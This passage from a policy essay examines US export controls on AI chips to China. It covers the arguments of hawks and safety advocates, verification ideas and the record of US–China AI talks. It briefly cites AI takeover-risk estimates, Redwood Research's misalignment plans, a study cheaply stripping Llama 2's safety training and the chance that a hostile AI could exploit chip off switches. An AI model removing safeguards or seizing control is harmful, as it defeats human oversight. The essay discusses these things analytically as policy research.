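A shortage of training chips also does not contain a model that its developer has already published. Researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to strip the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, arguing that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls at all. A safety advocate can accept much of this and still value a delay, but then needs a reason to think someone will use the time well.

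### Time to slow down

A developer that expects a rival to overtake it will not stop to examine a dangerous system, but one with a large enough lead can stop, fix the problems it finds and still be ahead. Amodei made this argument in 2025, suggesting that democracies could "spend" part of a one- or two-year lead on learning to inspect the inner workings of AI models before building much more powerful ones.

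An example shows how this differs from what hawks want. Suppose the best American system is four months ahead of the best Chinese one without chip controls and ten months ahead with them. The leading American developer can then pause for six months to test a new system while Chinese developers carry on at the same pace.

| Chip controls | Time spent on testing | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
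| No | None | America 4 months ahead |
| No | 6 months | China 2 months ahead |
| Yes | None | America 10 months ahead |
| Yes | 6 months | America 4 months ahead |

Without the controls, six months of testing would give China the lead. With them, the United States would be ten months ahead, and the same testing would reduce its lead to four months, which is what it would have with neither controls nor testing. In that case the safety advocate would gain six months of safety work while the hawk would gain nothing. If the United States skipped the testing, the hawk would keep the full ten months, and the safety advocate would gain little beyond a delay in China and the hope that someone will use the time later.

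The leader could also compromise by using three months of its ten-month lead for testing, which would leave it seven months ahead. Each month of testing shortens the lead by a month, but both groups can support every measure that lengthens it, from tighter thresholds to better enforcement, without agreeing on how to use it.

The Cold War offers a precedent for seeking security by keeping a lead over a rival. According to a Phenomenal World review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of American export controls, the controls of that period were meant to secure "strategic lead-times over the Soviet Union" and strengthen American industry.

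Some hawks would accept part of the safety advocates' bargain, because an army gains little from AI that it cannot control. Many of the rules that safety advocates have proposed would also barely reduce America's lead over China. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that recent American safety bills would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of proposals might add another 1 per cent. An American developer with ten times China's computing power could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

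Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, a drop in the advantage from 10 to 9.8 shortens that lead by log₁₀(10 ÷ 9.8), or about 0.9 per cent, which is three to six days. The cost estimate is rough, but even if it were ten times too low, the loss would be a month or two. So hawks and safety advocates can agree on modest testing rules as well as on chips. They disagree about a deliberate pause of several months, although the argument for the lead was that it would make such a pause possible.

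It is much less certain whether any leader would take such a pause. The example treats the United States as a single developer, but a company's nearest rival is usually another American company. Suppose the leading firm is two months ahead of the next American firm. It can pause for two months before losing first place, whether China is four months behind or ten. The controls therefore give a company acting alone no extra time to pause.

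The American firms can use all ten months only if something makes them stop together, such as a law, a government order or an agreement among themselves. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that if one company pauses, others might not. The safety case for chip controls therefore depends on domestic rules that many hawks, including Feith, oppose.

Safety researchers who plan for these situations don't assume that a lead will be used well. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a scenario called Plan C, in which the leading company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The plan assumes that the company will be biased towards carrying on, even at a large risk that AI systems will seize control, because it wants to win. Amodei was also sceptical about a slowdown, even among companies in democracies. He compared fighting the market to "trying to stop a freight train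 with your toe" and thought that even with truly compelling evidence of danger, a slowdown would be barely possible.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sorts the possibilities by how much political will they require. Plan A envisages ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, and Plan B envisages one to three years if the US government secures a lead. In Plan C, a leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. The ten-month lead in the example would be slightly more than Plan C requires but short of Plan B.

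*The current bottleneck is political will* reports one researcher's tentative estimates of the risk that AI systems take over: about 45 per cent under Plan D and 7 per cent under Plan A. The two plans differ in much more than time, so the estimates don't show the value of an extra month. They do suggest that the largest reductions come from an enforced international agreement, which chip controls alone cannot supply.

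The timing of a slowdown is a separate problem. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary company, Magma, to increase its AI capabilities aggressively at first. Once AI is speeding up software research more than about threefold, Magma might consider a long coordinated pause, among other options. On this plan, even a developer that worries about catastrophe would keep its lead for years and use it to slow down near the end.

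Until then, safety advocates and hawks want the same thing, so their agreement can last a long time without showing whether it is more than a coincidence. But if self-improving AI makes a lead grow, as Mast argued, the months just before that point are also the ones hawks would most want to keep. The two sides would then disagree when both think the stakes are highest.

### Slowing China without speeding up America

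Some safety advocates preferred chip controls to other ways of lengthening the American lead. Washington could also lengthen it by subsidising American laboratories, but dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to make them safe. Denying chips to China extends the four-month lead to ten months by delaying China, without speeding up the United States. To someone in Karnofsky's caution frame, chip controls are therefore the least objectionable way to compete.

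The argument works only if the chips denied to China don't go to American data centres instead. When supply is short, as Cass told Congress it was, refusing a Chinese order moves an American customer up the queue. Hawks count this as a benefit, but it means the controls speed up American AI as well as slowing China's.

If Nvidia had spare capacity, a blocked sale would mean fewer chips in the world, and the safety advocates would be right that controls don't accelerate American AI. Lost sales might even slow it slightly, because chip companies would earn less to spend on the next generation of processors. Sastry and colleagues list lower revenue for these companies among the drawbacks of export controls. But the effect depends on the market, and the advocates' claim was weakest in the shortage that Cass described.

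Sullivan's strategy also paired the controls with investment in American industry. Safety advocates could support one and oppose the other, but they could not make the government choose between them.

### Something to trade and a way to check

The bargaining argument concerns an eventual agreement with China, beyond the period of American advantage. China wants advanced chips, and the United States and its allies control the supply, so Washington could offer chips, or access to them, in return for limits on dangerous AI. It could also use the chips to check that China was respecting those limits.

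*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) models a policy of this kind on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States used its early lead in nuclear technology to promote peaceful uses and reduce the risks to global security. O'Keefe, a lawyer who co-wrote the compute governance paper, wants the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead in AI the same way. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a more ambitious proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It centres on a joint system with China for regulating AI, which the US government seeks after realising that it has no control over events while the race continues.

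Chips could help with verification. Suppose the two countries agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting to the government in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieved 30 per cent of that maximum, as Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 195 days to reach the limit. The 750 or so chips that the 2026 remote-access rule allows without a licence would need about 14 years.

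Inspectors who know where the chips are can rule out many violations without reading anyone's code. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry that would record each transfer of an AI chip, perhaps using a physical identifier in the chip. A large cluster would still need closer inspection, because its owner could use it to train a forbidden model or to run permitted ones. Chips might keep a secure log of their work, which the owner could show to inspectors without revealing trade secrets. Better information could also calm fears like those of the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet strength put pressure on the US government to build more missiles.

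Stronger versions would build the limits into the chips. Designers could restrict how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could link thousands of them into a training cluster. A regulator could issue each chip a digital licence that expires unless renewed. Chips could also require several parties to approve a large training run with cryptographic signatures before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The paper calls such enforcement "highly speculative" and warns that criminals, or even a hostile AI system, might learn to use a remote off switch.

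Checks on the location of chips are closer to being implemented, and both groups could use them. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. Its sponsors want to stop smuggling to China. Astral Codex Ten points out that the same technology could help monitor a future international pause.

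American restrictions can also undermine this kind of verification. If China builds its own chips without American technology, it won't need American licences, and its chips won't have to carry American identifiers. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips gives it a stronger economic incentive to build a separate supply chain, which would make it harder to govern AI through compute. Allen's answer to the hawks' critics, that China had already chosen self-reliance, only partly addresses this concern. If he is right, American bargaining power is temporary whatever Washington does, and safety advocates should want to use it soon.

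The bargaining argument also conflicts with the wish for fewer developers. Denying China as many chips as possible would help keep it away from the frontier, but a government that wants to monitor Chinese AI development through American hardware has to let China have some. Silicon Ranch tries to resolve this by proposing to ban all chip sales but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power through the cloud, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. Renting suits a bargain better than selling because the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the rules but cannot recall a chip already in a Chinese data centre. The author concedes that China would probably find the arrangement condescending.

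Bargaining power helps safety only if a government will trade it for safety. Hawks who value every extra month of lead over China have little reason to make that trade, and the Biden administration refused to negotiate over the controls.

Other officials have been more willing to trade, but for different things. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* reports that governments now negotiate export controls as part of trade deals. This shows that governments will relax the restrictions in exchange for something, but an official who does so for lower tariffs or a supply of raw materials uses up bargaining power that safety advocates hoped to save for an AI agreement. The 2026 remote-access rule has also put large-scale renting under the same licensing system as sales, so the kind of access that Silicon Ranch wanted to offer would need licences from Washington.

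## The safety-minded case against the controls, and the record of US–China talks

The bargaining argument for the controls depends on China one day agreeing to limits on dangerous AI. Some critics are as afraid of catastrophe as the safety advocates but think the controls make that agreement less likely. They believe withholding chips convinces Beijing that Washington is hostile and helps those in both countries who want to race. They also believe it makes "AI safety" start to look like a euphemism for holding China back, which undercuts Chinese researchers and officials who urge caution.

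These critics can accept that the controls lengthen the American lead, but they object that the controls make cooperation with China less likely. The tentative estimates of takeover risk for Greenblatt's Plan A (7 per cent) and Plan D (45 per cent) give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If cooperation brought the lower risk and its absence the higher one, a policy that made cooperation 10 percentage points less likely would add 0.10 × 38, or 3.8 points, to the risk. The controls would have to remove more risk than that in other ways. For someone who gives cooperation only a 5 per cent chance to begin with, the controls could add at most 1.9 points this way, so the argument won't persuade people who have already given up on a deal.

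### How the controls could backfire

In "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'", Zilan Qian objects to the label itself. According to the blog Silicon Ranch, which defended the label in reply, she argues that the controls are not AI safety and that Americans who treat them as such damage safety work in China and elsewhere. She describes AI researchers who presented their work on export controls to Chinese people, or assumed that Chinese people supported it. She explains the misunderstanding with the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend on their position.

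The harm would then spread well beyond chips. An American who wants to compare ways of testing models with a Chinese laboratory comes from the same community as the people who want to cut off its hardware. Silicon Ranch argues that the laboratory would likely reject the approach, just as nobody takes health advice from a person who has just stabbed them.

The blog accepts that Qian has identified real problems but blames the researchers for them. It also wants "AI safety" to cover human rights abuses by governments as well as catastrophic risk. This broader definition makes the label harder to defend against Qian, because it would include surveillance, which hawks already cite as a reason to restrict China in particular.

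Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has used the phrase in much the way Qian fears Chinese listeners will hear it. Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, reports in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that he said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Bessent later led the American side in AI talks with China.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in The Cairo Review, focuses more on how the two governments will react to each other. It argues that if Washington restricts chips because it thinks the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (a lead big enough to dominate everyone else for good), Beijing has reason to fear American success even if it had no plans to build AGI itself. Neither government would then want to slow down, and either might consider a cyber or physical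 attack on the other's data centres. Beijing might even move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, if it believed American companies were close to building AGI.

The essay argues that the main danger is one government wrongly believing that the other is pulling ahead, and that this danger is likely to grow as companies keep their best systems secret and work more closely with their governments. It quotes Amodei's own 2017 warning that a US–China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

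This part of the argument proves less about chips than it seems to, because the prospect of American AGI would frighten Beijing, and American companies would pursue AGI with or without export controls. Ending the controls might reassure Chinese leaders about American intentions, but it would not make the next American model less powerful. The essay also plays down what the United States would give up. It says the companies building China's best models have "little or no links to China's military", whereas Chhabra says Chinese cloud companies already serve the security services.

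Evidence about Chinese advocates of caution is thin. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for a large AI conference in July 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI". According to Sacks, a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said this made it very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

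This is a second-hand account of one person's remark, and the complaint was about language. The same administration had just told Nvidia that it would grant licences to sell the H20 in China. So talk of a race can weaken the Chinese side of the safety debate even while Washington is loosening the controls. A government could in principle keep the controls without talking about a race.

Talk of an AI race also makes it risky for American politicians to support cooperation. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Technology companies have used fear of China to oppose American safety rules.

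The Cairo Review describes a more practical obstacle. Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which complicates their participation in international AI conferences. The blacklists restrict named organisations, whereas the chip thresholds apply to the whole country, and Washington could exempt safety research from the blacklists without allowing any more chip sales.

### Is China racing towards AGI?

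All these objections become stronger if China's government isn't trying to build AGI. The United States would then be restricting chips to win a race it had partly imagined, and the restrictions might persuade Beijing to join. An article in Transformer makes this claim at length and calls the American account "overstated". It draws on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become true because people believe it.

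Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded two research institutes, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND. The article names both among the bodies that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China and AI. It is therefore criticising a position held by organisations that share Transformer's funder, so the funding gives readers no obvious reason to discount the criticism.

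Some of the evidence comes from the Chinese government's own publications. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, raise growth and cope with demographic problems. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a cautious commitment by the standards of such documents. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than a single decisive breakthrough.

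The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for any serious state-led AGI effort on the American model. Spending is also lower in China. Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

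The published plans are good evidence of priorities but weak evidence of what a government might do in secret. The lack of a central computing programme is harder to fake, because a very large cluster of chips is difficult to hide. But the same test would show that the United States isn't racing, because Washington hasn't pooled the nation's chips either and private companies are doing the racing there. In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The comparison of investments also leaves out whatever a company as big as Alibaba can fund from its own revenue.

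China's restraint may also be a result of the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make little sense for them to stake everything on ever-larger models. A defender of the controls could cite this as proof that the controls work, and predict that Chinese companies would start racing if they could buy the chips.

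Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, partly answers the critics. He says the AI+ plan closely matches how the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier, as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. That was around 2020, before the country-wide chip controls. The government's practical outlook therefore predates the chip shortage, although the shortage may explain why Chinese companies have followed it.

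American claims to the contrary have sometimes rested on little evidence. According to the *New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

On this evidence, Beijing had not made AGI a national project by the spring of 2026, though several Chinese companies were pursuing it. This most weakens the hawks' argument from self-improving AI, which presents China as a state determined to reach AGI first. It weakens the safety advocates' case for fewer developers less, because a private company can lose control of an AI system with or without a national AGI project.

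### Talks under Biden

If the critics are right, official talks should become rarer or less substantive after the United States tightens the controls, and improve after it loosens them.

| Date | US chip policy | Official talks with China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | – | China suspends maritime safety talks |
| October 2022 | First country-wide controls | – |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds | – |
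| November 2023 | – | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| April 2024 | – | Maritime safety talks resume |
| May 2024 | – | First AI talks, in Geneva |
| July 2024 | – | China suspends arms-control talks |
| November 2024 | – | Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking | – |
| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | – |
| December 2025 | Government allows H200 sales | – |
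| September 2026 | – | AI talks; agreement on an alert channel and a regular dialogue |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI |

The Geneva talks are the clearest case of the chip dispute entering a conversation about AI risk. Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, had agreed in California to hold them, a month after Washington tightened the thresholds. Chhabra and a State Department official led the American delegation. According to the separate accounts the two governments published afterwards, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

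A critic can fairly say that the controls used up time and goodwill at the only official US–China meeting on AI risk in those years. Still, China agreed to the meeting weeks after one of the biggest increases in the restrictions, and attended it. Factors besides the controls could explain why there was no second round, including the American election that November.

In July 2024 China suspended a different set of talks, on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, not chips. That may not be the real reason, but it fits an earlier case. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, retelling a *South China Morning Post* report, meetings between the two militaries on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, just after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The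 militaries resumed them in April 2024 and have met twice a year since.

China broke off the maritime talks two months before the first country-wide chip controls and returned six months after the United States had tightened them. If chips had been driving China's decisions, the order should have been different. Taiwan explains the break much better, and China returned when relations between the two governments were generally improving.

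Biden and Xi then agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, cites this as a precedent for the broader understanding that Trump and Xi reached two years later. The controls had been in force for two years when Biden and Xi made their agreement, so they hadn't prevented the two presidents from agreeing on a danger from AI. But neither side gave up much, because the agreement required no inspections and placed no restrictions on AI developers.

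### After Washington eased chip sales

The Cairo Review essay proposed building trust by pairing talks about AGI with looser controls on some technologies, such as the chips that run finished models. The Trump administration soon took a similar step for other reasons, easing restrictions on sales of the H20 and then the H200.

Cooperation on AI increased afterwards, but not quickly. American and Chinese delegations discussed AI in September 2026, fourteen months after the H20 decision and nine months after the H200 decision. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid and constructive and as part of trade consultations. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) also presented trade and AI as parts of one negotiation before a summit that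 week.

At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

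The alert channel is a safety measure of the kind that critics of the controls want, though a modest one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Each government also has to decide how serious an incident with one of its own models must be before it tells its rival.

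It is hard to credit the chip sales for any of this, because China bought few chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. If easing the controls helped, it must have helped mainly as a gesture.

Much else changed over the same period. The two governments fought a trade war in 2025 and then agreed a truce. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September 2026 produced better communication on AI risks, new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. AI talks could have grown out of this wider improvement in relations even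 without H20 sales to China. AI systems also became much more capable in those months, which gave both governments more reason to talk about accidents.

### The November exchange

The dialogue's next meeting was due in November 2026, but it is not established that it took place. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry for a date on 8 October, spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese news bulletin *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

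In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at the talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is closer to the safety advocates' main concern than anything the two governments had announced before.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, is the only source that gives 27 November as the date of the meeting. It says officials were preparing the meeting within the two countries' framework for trade consultations. A caption in Gilad Abiri's opinion article for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. No known report says that the delegations met on the 27th or that either government cancelled.

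Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the announcement of the remote-access rule. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. If new controls reliably damaged cooperation on AI, they would probably have done so then. Yet the Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI and did not mention chips.

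Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, thinks the new American restrictions made Chinese leaders more accommodating, at least for a while. She told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and sees Trump as its best hope of doing so. China also had ways to hit back. Its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, was due to expire later that month.

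Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed about AI in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", but does not mention the armed forces.

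The gap matters because China's wording could cover almost anything. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Nobody has explained how either country would check the other's compliance. It is also unclear, as Centrum.cz points out, whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If approving the operation were enough, an army could still let software choose most of its targets.

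### Controlling and engaging at the same time

Silicon Ranch argues that the United States can restrict chips and still work with China on safety. It ranks doing both as best for safety, controls alone as second best, and engagement alone as worst. Its model is nuclear policy, where governments try to stop the spread of weapons while helping one another with reactor safety and waste. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the chip controls, because most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the restrictions by signing a treaty that also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, whereas Washington imposed the chip controls on China without its consent.

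According to the blog, different people usually do the two jobs. The US government and RAND work on export controls, while Concordia AI and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, talk to Chinese developers. A Chinese engineer may distrust the US Commerce Department and still trust METR. The author says some of this work, including exchanges on companies' safety frameworks, has succeeded while the controls were in force. The author also calls it condescending to assume that Chinese companies would do nothing about safety without Western help.

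The Cairo Review essay partly supports this, although it was written against the controls. China presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025. At a meeting in Singapore that year, Chinese researchers worked with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and RAND to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They did so even though those three organisations are, according to the essay, major supporters of controlling AI through chips. But no leading Chinese AI company attended, and Beijing's position remained unclear.

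The controls did not end unofficial cooperation, though they may have reduced it. Silicon Ranch concedes that engagement continues "though slightly hindered", and agrees with Qian that preventing China from building frontier models hampers engagement unnecessarily. Its author didn't think the models of the time were dangerous enough to justify that.

The division of labour breaks down when governments negotiate. Chhabra defended the controls and also led the delegation to Geneva. Bessent, whose department helped to draft the November restrictions, led the September talks alongside China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. A week before the Shenzhen summit, according to Head Topics, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Only governments can agree to inspections or binding limits, so a conflict between the two roles would do the most harm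 in their negotiations. China kept talking to both men, which suggests that it can tolerate a negotiator who also wants to restrict it, at least on subjects as undemanding as these have been.

The two countries' militaries are another example. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the new chip rule and China's threat to retaliate. A separate group on preventing crises had met in Washington in early November. Both governments evidently want to avoid a collision at sea, whatever they think of each other's technology policy. A shared fear of losing control of AI could keep talks going in the same way.

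### Causes the record cannot separate

Since 2022 the two governments have held only a few official exchanges on AI, and nearly all of them coincided with other events. Tensions over Taiwan explain the suspensions better than chip controls do. Easier chip sales, the trade truce, Trump's personal dealings with Xi, and the growing power of AI systems could each have contributed to the improvement in 2026, and their effects can't be separated from the record.

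Diplomacy also affects the controls. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit. He told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". When relations improve, a president has more reason to loosen restrictions or delay new ones. So when easier chip sales coincide with friendlier talks, better relations may have caused both.

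Washington's attitude to regulation would limit any agreement even without chip controls. Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Racing may have produced this attitude, as a critic of the controls could argue, but then the desire to win explains both the controls and the refusal to accept limits, and removing the controls alone would leave the refusal in place.

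The two governments have also not tried to agree on anything that would require significant concessions. A statement about nuclear weapons, an alert channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions all leave AI companies free to build what they like. Such agreements have survived new chip controls, but this is weak evidence of whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres, or stop a promising training run, at the request of a government that is trying to keep it behind.

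If the two sides ever negotiate over limits of that kind, China will probably ask for chips in return, as its complaints in Geneva suggest. Qian and the Cairo Review could then argue that the controls had become an obstacle to a safety agreement, while safety advocates who support the controls could cite the same demand as proof that chips give Washington something to trade. Which view was right would depend on whether an American government was willing to sell the chips.

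## Who brought the controls about

If the chip controls have made an AI agreement with China harder to reach, as Qian and the Cairo Review essay argue, it matters who was responsible for them. Safety advocates would deserve a good deal of the blame and credit for the policy's effects if they designed it, but little if they only applauded what hawks were going to adopt anyway.

Jacob Davis, who writes for the socialist magazine Jacobin, says a network of experts designed the October 2022 rule with money from philanthropists who fear catastrophe from AI. In a more conventional history, the rule was the next step in a hawkish policy that began with Huawei in 2019. Both accounts could be partly right, if analysts with links to the safety movement worked out how to restrict China's access to chips and hawks supplied the political will.

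### A think tank and its funder

In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, published in Jacobin in 2024, Davis argues that the chip rule looked "carefully directed" and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was behind it. His main evidence is that senior White House officials had come from CSET, where they had written about using export rules to slow Chinese AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, often by calculation, how money and careers can do the most good. Many effective altruists regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

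Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021, and by that August CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and over $100 million to spend in the next five years. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

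Politico's 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money. A CSET spokesperson replied that the think tank had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Open Philanthropy said many of the AI policy groups it funded didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophic risk.

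Politico focused mainly on a campaign to make AI companies obtain licences for advanced systems. Many of the people it describes were Horizon fellows, technology specialists who worked in Congress and government departments while Open Philanthropy's money paid their salaries. But President Biden had approved the chip controls by early 2022, the year Open Philanthropy set up the programme. The fellows may have influenced later measures. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, one fellow supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

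A funder can steer a think tank by choosing its director and subject, without dictating its conclusions. CSET planned to spend its first two years studying AI and security, especially national competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge between countries. A donor with ordinary defence interests could have funded the same programme.

The idea of restricting technology exports to China was also circulating elsewhere. *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, called for the leading democracies to rethink their high-end technology exports, with semiconductors as its example. CNAS also had Open Philanthropy grants, among many other sources of income. Open Philanthropy funds so much of Washington's AI research that a grant alone is weak evidence of who originated an idea.

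### What CSET's analysts proposed

Davis's inference holds only if CSET's analysts wanted roughly what the government did in 2022. But on the central question of selling AI chips to China, their published advice was close to the opposite.

In late 2018, the Commerce Department asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Matheny (2019) responded on behalf of CSET, in the month it was founded, with *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. He advised the department to control the machines that make AI chips but not, for now, the chips themselves. He argued that if American companies couldn't sell the chips, China would learn to make its own and the United States would lose its influence as a supplier.

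He used the ban on Intel's Xeon processors as an example. China replaced them with locally designed chips in the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, which soon became the world's fastest and remained so for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Chinese chip industry gained a similar amount along with technical experience. CSIS later cited the Xeon ban to argue for controls on the whole country, because shell companies had kept another Chinese centre supplied. People could therefore use the same ban to support either policy, depending on whether they worried more about smuggling or about Chinese substitutes.

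Carrick Flynn, then at CSET, repeated Matheny's conclusions in more detail in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He thought controls on AI chips could work only if controls on chipmaking machines came first. He considered AI chips "not yet a promising target" for wider regulation and thought Washington should deny them only to particular users and for particular uses.

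Flynn and his CSET colleague Saif Khan then argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) that selling chips to China could give the United States more control over it than withholding them. Chipmaking machines account for up to 80 per cent of the cost of building a chip factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had more than 90 per cent of the world market for these machines, and China produced about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn reasoned that if the three governments refused to sell China the machines, its advanced factories would slowly wear out and China would have to keep importing its best chips. The exporting countries could then refuse to supply chips to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else.

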